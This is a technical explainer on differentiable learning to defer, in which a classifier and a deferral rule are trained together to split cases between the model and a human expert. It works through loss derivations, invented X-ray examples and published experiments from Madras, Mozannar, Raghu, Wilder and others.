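# Differentiable learning to defer: training a classifier only on the cases it keeps

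## Dividing cases between a classifier and a person

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems in which a trained model answers some cases and a person, called the *expert*, answers the rest. The model is usually a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. A *deferral rule* determines from the same input who answers each case. Papers also call this rule a rejector, a gate or a triage policy. Cases that stay with the classifier are called kept cases, and those that go to the expert are called deferred cases.

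Engineers normally train a classifier on every case they have. If a person is going to answer a third of the cases, the classifier's mistakes on that third do no harm, so it may be worth accepting more of them in exchange for fewer mistakes elsewhere. Since 2017, researchers have built methods that attempt this trade with gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers some measure of error. These methods train the classifier together with the rule that decides which cases go to the person, and they count the classifier's errors only on the cases it keeps. Basic theory gives a fair idea of when the resulting classifier could work better alongside a person than one trained on every case.

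*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Either a classifier or a radiologist answers for each X-ray, and the aim is a classifier that complements the radiologist, so that the pair makes fewer errors. Training requires the image, the correct label and the radiologist's own answer. The label and the answer can differ even though both come from doctors. The label might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the answer that of a single radiologist who had no part in the consensus. She may also know things about the patient that the image does not show and the training data do not record.

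The hospital could instead show her the classifier's prediction and let her decide. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, scoring them against the combined judgment of five experienced specialists. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Diagnoses got better where the AI was very confident and worse where it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also treated them as independent evidence, although both readings drew on the same X-ray. On the images where the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone were more accurate than it was. In the best allocation the researchers worked out, most cases went to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.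 This is good evidence for dividing the work, but it is little evidence about specialised training, because the AI was an existing model that had not been trained for dividing cases.

### The system loss

The X-ray is x, its correct label is y, the classifier's prediction is m(x) and the radiologist's answer is h. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 when the classifier keeps the case and 1 when the case goes to the radiologist. A loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training usually relies on the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the patient has pneumonia and the classifier gave pneumonia a probability of 0.9, the log loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.1 it is 2.3, so confident mistakes get a high loss. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras,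 Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) applies the log loss to the human as well, which requires the human to give a probability and not just a label.

The *system loss* is the average loss of whoever answers each case. In the form that Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, give it:

L(m, r) = average over cases of [ (1 − r(x)) · ℓ(m(x), y) + r(x) · ℓ(h, y) ]

Because r(x) is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero in each case. The classifier's loss on a deferred X-ray is multiplied by zero, however large it is.

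*Coverage* is the fraction of cases that the classifier keeps. Radiologists' time is scarce (those in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took 2.8 minutes per patient without AI), so a hospital may set a *deferral cap*, b, the largest fraction of cases that may go to the radiologist. The pair shows *complementarity* if its system loss is lower than that of either the classifier or the expert alone. *Capacity* is how rich a set of functions the classifier can represent. A large neural network has much more capacity than a linear model.

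Most of the literature also assumes, more for convenience than realism, that the expert's behaviour stays fixed during training. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.74% early in the morning and 71.70% late in the morning.

### Four X-rays

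The following numbers are invented. They give the log loss of each reader on four X-rays.

| X-ray | Classifier's loss | Radiologist's loss | Better reader | Loss under the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | Classifier | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | Radiologist | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | Classifier | 0.4 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.3 | Radiologist | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | | 0.25 |

The classifier is the worse reader overall, and a hospital that had to choose one of the two would choose the radiologist. Still, giving X-rays A and C to the classifier lowers the average loss from 0.40 to 0.25. Giving it C helps even though it is unsure about that X-ray (a loss of 0.4 means it gave the correct label a probability of 0.67), because the radiologist was even less sure, at 0.55.

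With a cap of b = 0.25, only one of the four X-rays may go to the radiologist. It should be D, because her reading lowers the loss by 0.9 on D and by 0.7 on B. The system loss is then 0.425, slightly higher than if she read all four, so the pair has no complementarity under this cap.

Now suppose that someone retrains the classifier on A and C only. Its losses on those two fall to 0.05 and 0.2, while its losses on B and D, which are no longer in its training data, rise to 3.0 each. Tested on all four X-rays, the new classifier does badly, with an average loss of 1.56. But when the radiologist reads B and D, the system loss is 0.19 instead of 0.25. Training a classifier only on the cases it keeps could therefore improve the system even if it makes the classifier worse on its own. Whether actual training can achieve this is an empirical question.

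### Why the division is hard to learn

The best division is obvious in the table because it lists both losses, but neither is available for a new patient. Computing them requires the correct label, which the hospital is trying to find out, and the radiologist's answer, which exists only if she has already read the X-ray. Okati and colleagues note that their own method has the same problem, since the best assignment depends on how the label and the human's answer are distributed for that input, and nobody can evaluate this directly for an unseen case. The deferral rule therefore has to predict from the image alone whether the classifier or the radiologist is likely to do better.

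A yes-or-no assignment also makes gradient descent unsuitable for training the deferral rule, because small changes to the rule usually leave the system loss unchanged. Suppose a rule computes a score for each X-ray and defers when the score is above 0.5. It already defers D and gives B a score of 0.48, so the system loss is 0.425. A small change to the rule's parameters raises B's score to 0.481, but the classifier still keeps B and the loss stays the same. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't indicate how to change the parameters, even though the loss would drop abruptly to 0.25 once B's score passed 0.5. Training the classifier on its error count instead of log loss creates the same problem. Madras and colleagues avoided it by replacing the yes-or-no assignment with a probability of deferring, which changes smoothly.

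The best classifier depends on which cases it keeps, and the best deferral rule depends on how well the classifier does on each case. Fixing either one first may lead to a poor choice of the other.

### Rejection at a constant cost

In an older, simpler version of the problem, the classifier may decline to answer and receives a fixed penalty, c, each time it does. The standard solution goes back to C. K. Chow's work, published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for a setting where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none and c is below 0.5. Let η_y(x) be the probability that y is the correct label of X-ray x. Chow's rule is to reject x when the largest of these probabilities is at most 1 − c, and otherwise to answer with the most probable label. The rule follows from choosing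 the smaller average penalty, which is 1 minus the largest probability for answering and c for rejecting. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers if the largest probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, and otherwise rejects.

The rule does not depend on who handles the rejected case. At c = 0.2, it rejects an X-ray whose most probable label has a probability of 0.7. If the radiologist is right on only 60% of X-rays like this one, handing it over raises the chance of an error from 30% to 40%. The classifier keeps an X-ray whose most probable label has a probability of 0.9, even if the radiologist would get 98% of such images right. In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind and passes those cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. It would have been better to use the model's answer, even though its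 confidence was low.

They also proved that if the expert has the same loss on every case, that loss merges with the fixed charge, and learning to defer becomes rejection at a constant cost. So the older rule is fine where a rejected case goes to, say, a laboratory test that always gives the right result for the same fee, but a radiologist's loss varies from case to case.

### The ideal division

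Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible pair for the case where the loss counts errors and where the classifier and the deferral rule may be any functions at all. In the notation used above, their Proposition 2 reads:

m\*(x) = the label y with the largest η_y(x)

r\*(x) = 1 if P(h = y | x) ≥ the largest η_y(x), and 0 otherwise

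Here P(h = y | x) is the probability that the expert is right on an input x. The classifier predicts the most probable label unless the expert is at least as likely to be right, in which case it defers. This is Chow's rule with the constant 1 − c replaced by the expert's probability of being right on that input. The X-ray at 0.7 now stays with the classifier, because the radiologist's probability of being right is only 0.6, and the one at 0.9 goes to her.

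The proof can treat each X-ray separately, because unrestricted functions can do one thing on one image and something unrelated on the next. If the classifier keeps x, the chance of an error is 1 minus the probability of the label it gives, which is smallest for the most probable label. If x goes to the expert, the classifier's answer has no effect. The most probable label is therefore a best choice either way, and all that remains is to compare its probability with the expert's. (The result later became a yardstick for training methods: a loss is *consistent* if minimising it over all functions leads to an ideal division.)

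A person can be more accurate than an ideal classifier only by having information that the classifier lacks. A radiologist who had only the image could never beat the most probable label, since her chance of being right would be a weighted average of the η_y(x), and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. In their chest X-ray tests, Mozannar and Sontag assumed that the image was sufficient for finding the label. They write that with enough data and a rich enough model, the classifier would not need an expert, so in one test they hid the left part of every X-ray from the classifier. Outside such tests, radiologists can have useful information beyond the image. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, access to the patient's clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

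### What this means for specialising

The formula for m\* contains neither the deferral rule nor the expert. It describes the ordinary classifier a hospital would want if it had no radiologists and automated every case. This classifier can be right on B and D without becoming less accurate on A and C, so there is no tradeoff between them.

The same result holds in other settings. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states it for any loss function when each rejection carries a fixed penalty. In the setting of Mou and colleagues, where the expert's skill drifts over the day, the ideal deferral rule depends on the time but the ideal classifier does not. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) extends the result to a chain of stages where the system can either answer or pass the case on. The best classifiers are the same no matter how the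 system decides when to defer.

Specialising can therefore help only when a model can't match the ideal ordinary classifier because its capacity or data is limited. Mozannar and Sontag expected letting a model focus on cases the expert handles poorly to bring larger gains under those conditions.

A classifier with limited capacity can benefit from specialising. Suppose (again an invented example) that pneumonia means a lung opacity above 0.6 in adults and above 0.4 in children, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the classifier can only apply a single cut-off to this measurement. Training on all patients then produces a cut-off that misreads some adults, some children or both. If the radiologist reads the children, the classifier can set its cut-off at 0.6 and make no errors on adults. A classifier with enough capacity to use a different cut-off for each age group would not have this advantage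 from specialising.

When data is scarce, it is less clear whether a classifier benefits from concentrating on the cases it keeps. A large network may be able to represent the ideal classifier but fail to learn it, because a few thousand X-rays are too few to determine the right parameters. Concentrating on the kept cases might then help, but the network would also learn from fewer images. The deferred images could have helped it learn general features of lungs that are useful for the kept cases too. We cannot use the ideal rule to determine which effect is larger, because it assumes that the probabilities are already known.

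## 2017–2018: a deferral probability inside the log-likelihood

Madras and colleagues posted the first version of their method in November 2017 and presented the final version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. They cared about fairness as much as accuracy. If a model passes some decisions to a judge or a doctor, the people affected receive a mixture of model and human answers, which can be unfair even when the model is fair. Madras and colleagues therefore wanted to evaluate the whole system's answers during training, and they began by writing down the probability that the system assigns to the correct labels.

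### From a likelihood to a loss

Engineers usually train a classifier by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the correct labels in the training data the highest probability. With two parties answering, the probability of a label depends on who answered. Let p_i be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of case i, and q_i the probability that the expert gives to it. A switch, s_i, equals 0 if the classifier answers and 1 if the expert does. The likelihood of all the labels is then

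P = product over cases of [ p_i^(1 − s_i) · q_i^(s_i) ]

Any number to the power of 0 is 1, so each case contributes only the probability from the model or person that answered it. If the classifier keeps one X-ray with p = 0.9 and the radiologist answers another with q = 0.8, the likelihood of the two labels is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log P = sum over cases of [ (1 − s_i) · (−log p_i) + s_i · (−log q_i) ]

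For the two X-rays this is 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328. Every case now has a loss of its own, and the total is the system loss with log loss on both sides, added up instead of averaged. (Anyone checking this against the paper should watch the signs. The symbol ℓ is a log probability where Madras and colleagues derive the likelihood and a loss where they describe training.)

The switch is still a yes-or-no choice, so gradient descent cannot train it. The next step is to let a biased coin set the switch. The coin lands on "defer" with probability π(x), and a trainable function called the *gate* computes that probability from the input. Averaging the loss of one case over many tosses gives

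L = (1 − π(x)) · (−log p) + π(x) · (−log q)

This is the *gated log loss*. The idea comes from the mixture of experts, a 1991 design in which a gating network weights the outputs of several other networks. Here a person takes the place of one of those networks, and training cannot change the person's answers. The loss can also add a fixed penalty, γ, to the human expert's loss for each deferral. Some losses proposed since 2023 take the logarithm outside the sum instead of inside it.

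### What the classifier and the gate learn from a case

Write ℓ_m for the classifier's log loss on a case, −log p, and ℓ_h for the expert's, −log q. Suppose for now that the classifier and the gate have separate parameters. The classifier's parameters, θ, affect only ℓ_m, so the gradient for the classifier is

∂L/∂θ = (1 − π) · ∂ℓ_m/∂θ

The classifier's gradient on each case is the ordinary training gradient multiplied by the probability of keeping the case, so a case that the gate almost always defers hardly changes the classifier's parameters.

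The gate computes a raw score, g, called a logit, and converts it to a probability with the S-shaped function π = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The slope of that function is π(1 − π), and increasing π by a small amount changes the loss by ℓ_h − ℓ_m times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

∂L/∂g = π(1 − π) · (ℓ_h − ℓ_m)

If the expert's loss on the case is lower than the classifier's, the gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the probability of deferring.

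If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on one case, the expert gives it 0.9, and π is 0.3, then their losses are 0.511 and 0.105. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.105 = 0.389. The gate's gradient is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.105 − 0.511) = −0.085, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the logit by 0.085 and π from 0.30 to about 0.32. The classifier learns from this case with a weight of 0.7, so the gradient on its raw score is −0.28 instead of the −0.4 it would be in ordinary training.

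A penalty for deferring can reverse the direction of the gate's update. With γ = 0.5, the expert's loss on the same case becomes 0.605 and the gradient becomes +0.020, so π falls.

The label and the expert's answer are used only in the training losses. The gate's only input is x, so it also works for a new patient.

### Sampling the switch

To train the switch, Madras and colleagues used the Concrete relaxation, a technique that other researchers had developed for passing gradients through random yes-or-no choices. It replaces the coin toss with a number between 0 and 1:

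s̃ = σ( (g + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ )

Here σ is the same S-shaped function, u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Because s̃ changes smoothly with g, gradient descent can work with it. At a low temperature, s̃ is nearly always close to 0 or 1. For example, with π = 0.3 and u = 0.9, s̃ is 0.79 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. Higher temperatures give smoother gradients but approximate a real choice less closely.

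This machinery is unnecessary for the gated log loss. The loss of a case is linear in the switch, so replacing s with π gives its exact average over coin tosses without sampling. Sampling the relaxed switch can even bias the average loss. At a temperature of 1, s̃ averages about 0.36 when π = 0.3, so the relaxed loss in the worked case averages 0.364 instead of the correct 0.389. Mozannar and Sontag looked at the code that Madras and colleagues released and found that it uses the probability directly.

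The fairness term is different because it is not linear. It penalises the absolute gap between the system's average answers for two groups, among people with the same correct label. Suppose the switches can fall in two equally likely ways, one favouring the first group by 0.1 and the other favouring the second group by 0.1. The gap is 0.1 either way, so the expected penalty is 0.1. Replacing the switches with probabilities averages the two outcomes before measuring the gap, which gives a penalty of zero. Madras and colleagues squared the gaps instead of taking absolute values, which let them compute the expectation in closed form.

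### What the stop-gradient blocks

So far the gate and the classifier have been separate. In the full method the gate may also take the classifier's prediction as an input, which makes sense, since a prediction near 0.5 suggests that the classifier is unsure. But then the classifier's output, m, affects the loss in two ways, and its gradient has two terms:

∂L/∂m = (1 − π) · ∂ℓ_m/∂m + (ℓ_h − ℓ_m) · ∂π/∂m

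The first term improves the classifier's prediction, while the second changes the prediction to influence whether the classifier or the expert answers. If the expert is better on a case and the gate defers more often when the classifier's confidence is low, the second term pushes that confidence down, whether or not lower confidence is justified.

In the 2017 version, the classifier computed one score and compared it with two cut-offs, answering "positive" above the upper one, "negative" below the lower one and "I don't know" in between. With softened cut-offs at −1 and 1, a score of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5 and a deferral probability of 0.46, while a score of 2 gives 0.94 and 0.22. Both values come from the same score, so the prediction can't be adjusted independently of the probability of deferring.

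The optional stop-gradient treats the prediction as a constant when it enters the gate, which removes the second term. The first term keeps its factor of 1 − π, and the gate's own parameters are trained as before.

Two later papers describe the method in a way that doesn't fit these equations, in which the classifier adapts to the expert, although only through the gate. Mozannar and Sontag wrote that the method does not let the model adapt to the expert, because the stop-gradient leaves the classifier training on ordinary log loss by itself. That would be true if every case had a weight of 1, but in the gated log loss the weight is 1 − π with or without the stop-gradient, and π depends on the expert. If the worked case had a worse expert, one who gives the correct label a probability of 0.55, the gate's gradient would change from −0.085 to +0.018. π would then fall instead of rising, and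 the classifier's weight on the case would grow instead of shrinking. Mozannar and Sontag also found that one of the paper's settings did not match the released code, so they may have been describing the code and not the published loss.

The gated log loss of Madras and colleagues neither applies a constant penalty to each deferral nor trains the classifier on all cases, though Okati and colleagues group the method with those that do both. The constant penalty belongs to rejection learning, which Madras and colleagues used as a comparison. A simpler version of their method does train the classifier on all cases, then fits the deferral rule to the finished classifier.

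The weights affect the trained classifier only when its capacity is limited, as with the single cut-off for adults and children. A classifier of unlimited capacity can minimize the loss at each input separately, and multiplying the loss at one input by 0.7 or by 0.1 does not move the minimum there.

### How one side can take over

For fixed values of the two losses, the expected loss is linear in π, so its minimum is at 0 or 1 and training pushes the gate towards one of them. The gradients shrink near both values.

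| Probability of deferring, π | Classifier's weight, 1 − π | Factor in the gate's gradient, π(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.2100 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0900 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

At the start of training, a two-label classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Almost any competent expert does better, so the gate begins to defer more. The classifier then learns from these cases with less weight and improves more slowly, which keeps its loss high and pushes the gate further toward deferring. Once π reaches 0.99, the classifier learns at a fiftieth of the speed it would at π = 0.5, even if it could learn the case easily. The gate is also harder to move back, because it needs a loss gap 25 times as large to change as fast as it did at π = 0.5.

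The opposite can also happen. The expert's losses are fixed, while a large network can reduce its training losses to nearly zero. The gate then defers less, the classifier's weight approaches 1, and the expert's answers stop mattering. This is good only if the classifier is equally accurate on new cases, and a network that has memorised its training data usually isn't. Mozannar and Sontag later found that the gate ended up never deferring on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and proved that the loss is inconsistent.

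The 2017 version made this second outcome more likely. Its penalty for deferring, as printed, was γ log π, which falls without limit as π approaches 0. For a gate with its own logit, the penalty adds γ(1 − π) to the gradient. At π = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this pushes towards keeping the case with a strength of 0.099, ten times that of the opposite push from an expert whose loss is lower by 1. A fixed penalty doesn't have this problem, because it is multiplied by π(1 − π) in the gradient, just as the difference in loss is.

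Training does not have to fail. The equations show that a system can settle into either of two stable behaviors. Which one it settles into depends on the starting values, how quickly each part learns, and whether the inputs contain a pattern that separates the cases the expert handles well from those the expert handles badly.

### Experiments with simulated experts

Madras and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, using a second neural network as the expert in each. The first, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. The task was to use a defendant's age, sex, prior charges and the type and degree of the current charge to predict whether the defendant would commit a crime while on bail. The second, Heritage Health, contains patients' laboratory tests, prescriptions and insurance claims. The task was to predict whether a patient's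 Charlson index, a score of serious illnesses related to the risk of death, was above zero.

Each simulated expert had a piece of information that the classifier lacked.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 7,718 | 46,769 |
| Test cases | 3,309 | 20,044 |
| Expert's extra information | Whether the defendant committed a violent crime | The patient's main group of conditions |
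| Expert's error rate | 24% | 16% |
| Ordinary classifier's error rate | 29% | 21% |
| Groups compared for fairness | Black and non-black defendants | Patients over and under 70 |

The expert's extra information for COMPAS is odd because it is part of the outcome the expert is supposed to predict, so no judge could have it in advance. It does create a clean test, in which the expert knows the answer for one group of defendants and has no advantage on the rest. The networks had only 5 hidden units for COMPAS and 20 for Heritage Health, so their capacity was limited and specialising could in principle help.

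The researchers compared learning to defer with rejection learning, which does not use the expert's answers in training. At test time, the same expert answered the passed cases for both methods. The researchers had also proved that the two methods coincide when the expert's loss is constant. To check this, they trained a deferring model with an expert who was always right, and its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was almost the same as the rejecting model's.

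One of the three types of expert was accurate but not trained for fairness. With this expert, deferring gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than rejecting did, mostly because the model made the system fairer rather than more accurate. Another expert was highly biased, because the second network was trained with a reward for treating the two groups differently. Deferring still did better than rejecting. The deferring model deferred at different rates for the two groups, which offset some of the expert's bias, and it could also defer less overall.

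The inconsistent expert is the most informative one for dividing cases. The researchers flipped this expert's predictions with a probability of 30% for defendants below the average age in COMPAS and for men in Heritage Health. If the COMPAS expert's original error rate was 24% for younger defendants, as it was overall, the flips raised it to about 40%. The flips made the expert less accurate overall than the classifier, although it still had its extra information, so a hospital or court choosing between the two would have dropped the expert.

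The deferring model was more accurate than the rejecting model at every deferral rate. The best deferring models, paired with the expert, were also more accurate than either the expert or an ordinary classifier alone, so the pair showed complementarity in accuracy. On COMPAS, deferring the first 40% or so of cases improved the system, while the first 10% of cases that the rejecting model passed on were not much better choices than the last 10%. The deferring model did better because it sent the expert more cases from the group on which the expert was reliable and fewer from the other group. Across four subgroups defined by the fairness attribute and the expert's reliability, the most accurate deferring models also had the highest accuracy on their weakest subgroup.

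This is good evidence that a gate should learn from the expert's record, but weaker evidence for training the classifier on the cases it keeps. A gate that learned to avoid the unreliable group would beat rejection learning even with an ordinary classifier, and the comparison doesn't separate the gate's effect from that of the classifier's training.

For accurate experts, Madras and colleagues reported results from a simpler method than joint training, which did about as well. They trained an ordinary classifier, then tried 1,000 random combinations of cut-offs on its score, with a pair of cut-offs for each of the two groups. This search was faster and more effective than fitting the cut-offs by gradient descent, apparently because the loss had many local minima, points where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Cut-offs on a score cannot account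 for an expert who is unreliable about young defendants, so for the inconsistent expert the researchers jointly trained the classifier and a gate that receives the input.

### Training the gate with rewards

A later variant trains the gate by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Li and Passonneau (2024), in *Joint Training for Selective Prediction*, applied it to grading students' written answers to science questions. A classifier gives each answer one of three grades, such as correct, partially correct and incorrect, and the gate decides whether to leave the answer to a teacher. The gate uses its own language model to read the answer and also receives the classifier's internal representation of it.

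Training has three stages. The classifier first trains alone for ten rounds on ordinary log loss. Its parameters then stay frozen while the gate trains for ten rounds to predict whether the classifier is wrong. Finally, both train together. Li and Passonneau found by experiment that each part needs its own warm-up, since the gate has nothing to learn from until the classifier makes reasonable decisions. Under the gated log loss, a warm-up also removes the early period when the expert does better than the barely trained classifier in every comparison.

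The reward depends on whether the classifier was right and whether the gate deferred. After trying hundreds of settings they gave 0.5 for keeping a correct answer, 0.4 for deferring a wrong one, 0.1 for deferring a correct one and nothing for keeping a wrong one. The method, called policy gradient, raises the probability of actions with high rewards. Because there are only two actions, the expected reward is an exact sum, and for a fixed classifier its gradient on the gate's logit has a familiar form:

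∂R/∂g = π(1 − π) · (reward for deferring − reward for keeping)

This gradient has the same form as the gate's gradient from 2018, but with fixed rewards in place of the two log losses and the opposite sign, because training maximises a reward. It also shrinks towards zero as the deferral probability approaches 0 or 1.

The classifier's training differs more, because Li and Passonneau's joint loss adds the classifier's ordinary log loss on every answer, with no factor 1 − π. A deferred answer therefore counts as much as a kept one. The gate still influences the classifier through the classifier's internal representation, which the gate takes as input. Madras and colleagues block this kind of route with a stop-gradient but keep the factor 1 − π.

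The tests don't use a real teacher either. When the gate defers, the system receives the correct grade, so deferring can never lower accuracy. The table gives results for the better classifier on four collections of student answers. Accuracy is for the whole system, with the share of deferred answers in brackets.

| Collection | Classifier alone | Classifier and gate trained separately | Trained jointly with rewards |
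|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE (electricity) | 79.4% | 83.4% (7.8%) | 85.3% (8.2%) |
| SciEntsBank (school science) | 75.1% | 76.8% (3.4%) | 80.0% (8.6%) |
| Mid-PHYS (school physics) | 79.5% | 80.8% (3.5%) | 83.3% (5.9%) |
| ISTUDIO (statistics) | 83.2% | 85.0% (2.5%) | 85.8% (1.8%) |

On SciEntsBank, joint training deferred 5.2 percentage points more answers and gained 3.2 points of accuracy, so the correct grades from the extra deferrals could account for all of the gain. Extra deferrals cannot explain the gains on BEETLE, where the deferral rates were nearly equal, or on ISTUDIO, where joint training deferred less. When tested on all answers without the gate, the classifier also improved by 0.7 to 1.6 points on three of the four collections and got slightly worse on SciEntsBank. These improvements come from training two related tasks together rather than from specialising, since the classifier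 was still trained on the deferred answers.

The rewards are also equivalent to rejection with a constant penalty. Let e be the probability that the classifier is wrong about an answer. With the chosen rewards, the average reward is 0.1(1 − e) + 0.4e for deferring and 0.5(1 − e) for keeping, so deferring is better only when e is above 0.5. Li and Passonneau also tested a version that gave zero for bad decisions, d for deferring a wrong answer and 1 − d for keeping a correct one, and they varied d. In this version, deferring has the higher average reward when e is above 1 − d. With BERT, a widely used language model, as the classifier on BEETLE, the deferral rate stayed low until d reached 0.95 and then jumped from around 10% to nearly 90%. At that setting, deferring is better for every answer with more than a 5% chance of error, and the classifier was wrong about roughly a fifth of the answers.

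## 2019–2020: separate training, joint training and a gate that never deferred

The experiments of Madras and colleagues did not settle whether a specialised classifier helps. A fair test needs a system in which the rule learns about the expert while the classifier trains on every case as usual. This is called *separate training*. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues built an early example for diagnosing eye disease in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019). Two papers from 2020 then compared separate training with *joint training*, in which the classifier also learns from the system's loss.

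### An ordinary classifier and a forecast of the doctors' errors

The disease was diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist. Raghu and colleagues first trained a large image network on all their training photographs, with the doctors' grades as labels. If three doctors gave a photograph the grades 2, 3 and 3, the target was a probability of one third for grade 2 and two thirds for grade 3. This step did not take into account who would later read each photograph.

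Two small networks then estimated who was likely to be wrong. Both took the large network's internal representation of the photograph as their input. One predicted whether doctors would disagree. To train it, the researchers split each photograph's grades into two halves and recorded whether both halves led to the same decision about a specialist. The other predicted whether the large network's decision would differ from the doctors'. The difference between the two estimates gives each photograph a score:

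score(x) = estimated chance that a doctor is wrong − estimated chance that the classifier is wrong

The classifier keeps the photographs with the highest scores and the doctors read the rest. Predicting disagreement directly had some support, since Raghu, Blumer and colleagues had found in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) that it works better than training a classifier and working out the uncertainty from its output. But disagreement is an imperfect substitute for error, because doctors can all agree on a wrong diagnosis.

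Several doctors had discussed each test photograph and agreed on a reference grade. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the classifier about 4% of the time, while the best division of photographs between them had an error rate of about 3.5%. A hospital that looked only at the averages would have automated everything, even though doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs. Some of the improvement came from having more doctors read each photograph left to them and using the majority grade, which was possible because the total number of readings stayed the same.

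Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error, which no hospital could know in advance, lowered the error much further. Raghu and colleagues concluded that predicting better who will be wrong might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis. They did not test whether a classifier trained for its own share of the photographs would do better.

Mozannar and Sontag used a simpler version as their main comparison. One model learns the task from all cases, and another learns to predict whether the expert's answer matches the label. The system defers when the second model is more confident than the first. With unlimited capacity and data, this divides the cases ideally, because the ideal classifier is then the one trained on all cases. The method is also hard to beat in practice, and in 2023 Mozannar and colleagues still recommended trying it first.

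### Joint training on galaxies and tissue slides

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained the classifier and the rule together and measured the difference. (They believed they were the first to do so, and their paper does not cite Madras and colleagues.) Their system pays a cost, c, each time it asks a person, so the most direct objective is the gated loss with a fixed charge for deferring. Wilder and colleagues found that this often made training unstable. With π as the probability of asking, they blended the two answers first and then measured the loss of the blend:

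L = ℓ( (1 − π) · m(x) + π · h, y ) + c · π

Here h is a prediction that gives the person's answer a probability of 1. If π is 0.3, the person is right and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, then the blend gives that label a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72.

The paper allows any standard loss for ℓ. With log loss, blending concentrates the classifier's training on the person's mistakes, even where the rule gives a high probability of asking the person. This happens because the classifier's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by the share of the blended probability that comes from the classifier. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.9, if the person is right, the blend is 0.06 + 0.9 = 0.96 and the classifier's weight is 0.06/0.96, or about 0.06. If the person is wrong, all of the correct label's blended probability comes from the classifier, so the weight is 1. The gated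 loss would give a weight of 0.1 in both situations.

After training, the system either asks the person or uses the classifier's prediction. It asks when π is larger than (1 − π) times the classifier's highest probability. With π = 0.4, it asks if that probability is 0.6 (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below 0.4) but not if it is 0.9 (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, above 0.4).

Wilder and colleagues also tested a design based on the value of information. One network predicts the label from the input, a second predicts the person's answer, and a third predicts the label from both the input and the person's answer. The system calculates the expected gain from consulting the person and does so if the gain exceeds c. The separate version trains each network on its own target. The joint version smooths the whole calculation so that all three networks can be trained on the system's loss.

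Both tasks used answers from real people. In the first, Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's answer served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 served as the correct label. There were 10,000 training images and 4,000 test images. The second task, CAMELYON16, was to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. A pathologist with unlimited time labeled each tissue slide, and a panel working under realistic time pressure supplied the human answers. Only 127 slides had panel answers.

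The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus the cost of asking) in the value-of-information design. Each cell gives the average over query costs from 0 to 0.2, with the range in brackets. A negative number means joint training did worse.

| Task | One layer | Two layers, smaller | Two layers, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 38.9% (21.8 to 73.3) | 9.0% (2.1 to 14.0) | 8.9% (−1.1 to 13.5) |
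| Tissue slides | 4.5% (−3.1 to 10.4) | 1.8% (0.3 to 2.7) | 0.0% (0.0 to 2.3) |
| Tissue slides, missed cancer counts double | 5.1% (−1.3 to 15.2) | 1.9% (−0.8 to 4.9) | 1.7% (−0.7 to 2.3) |

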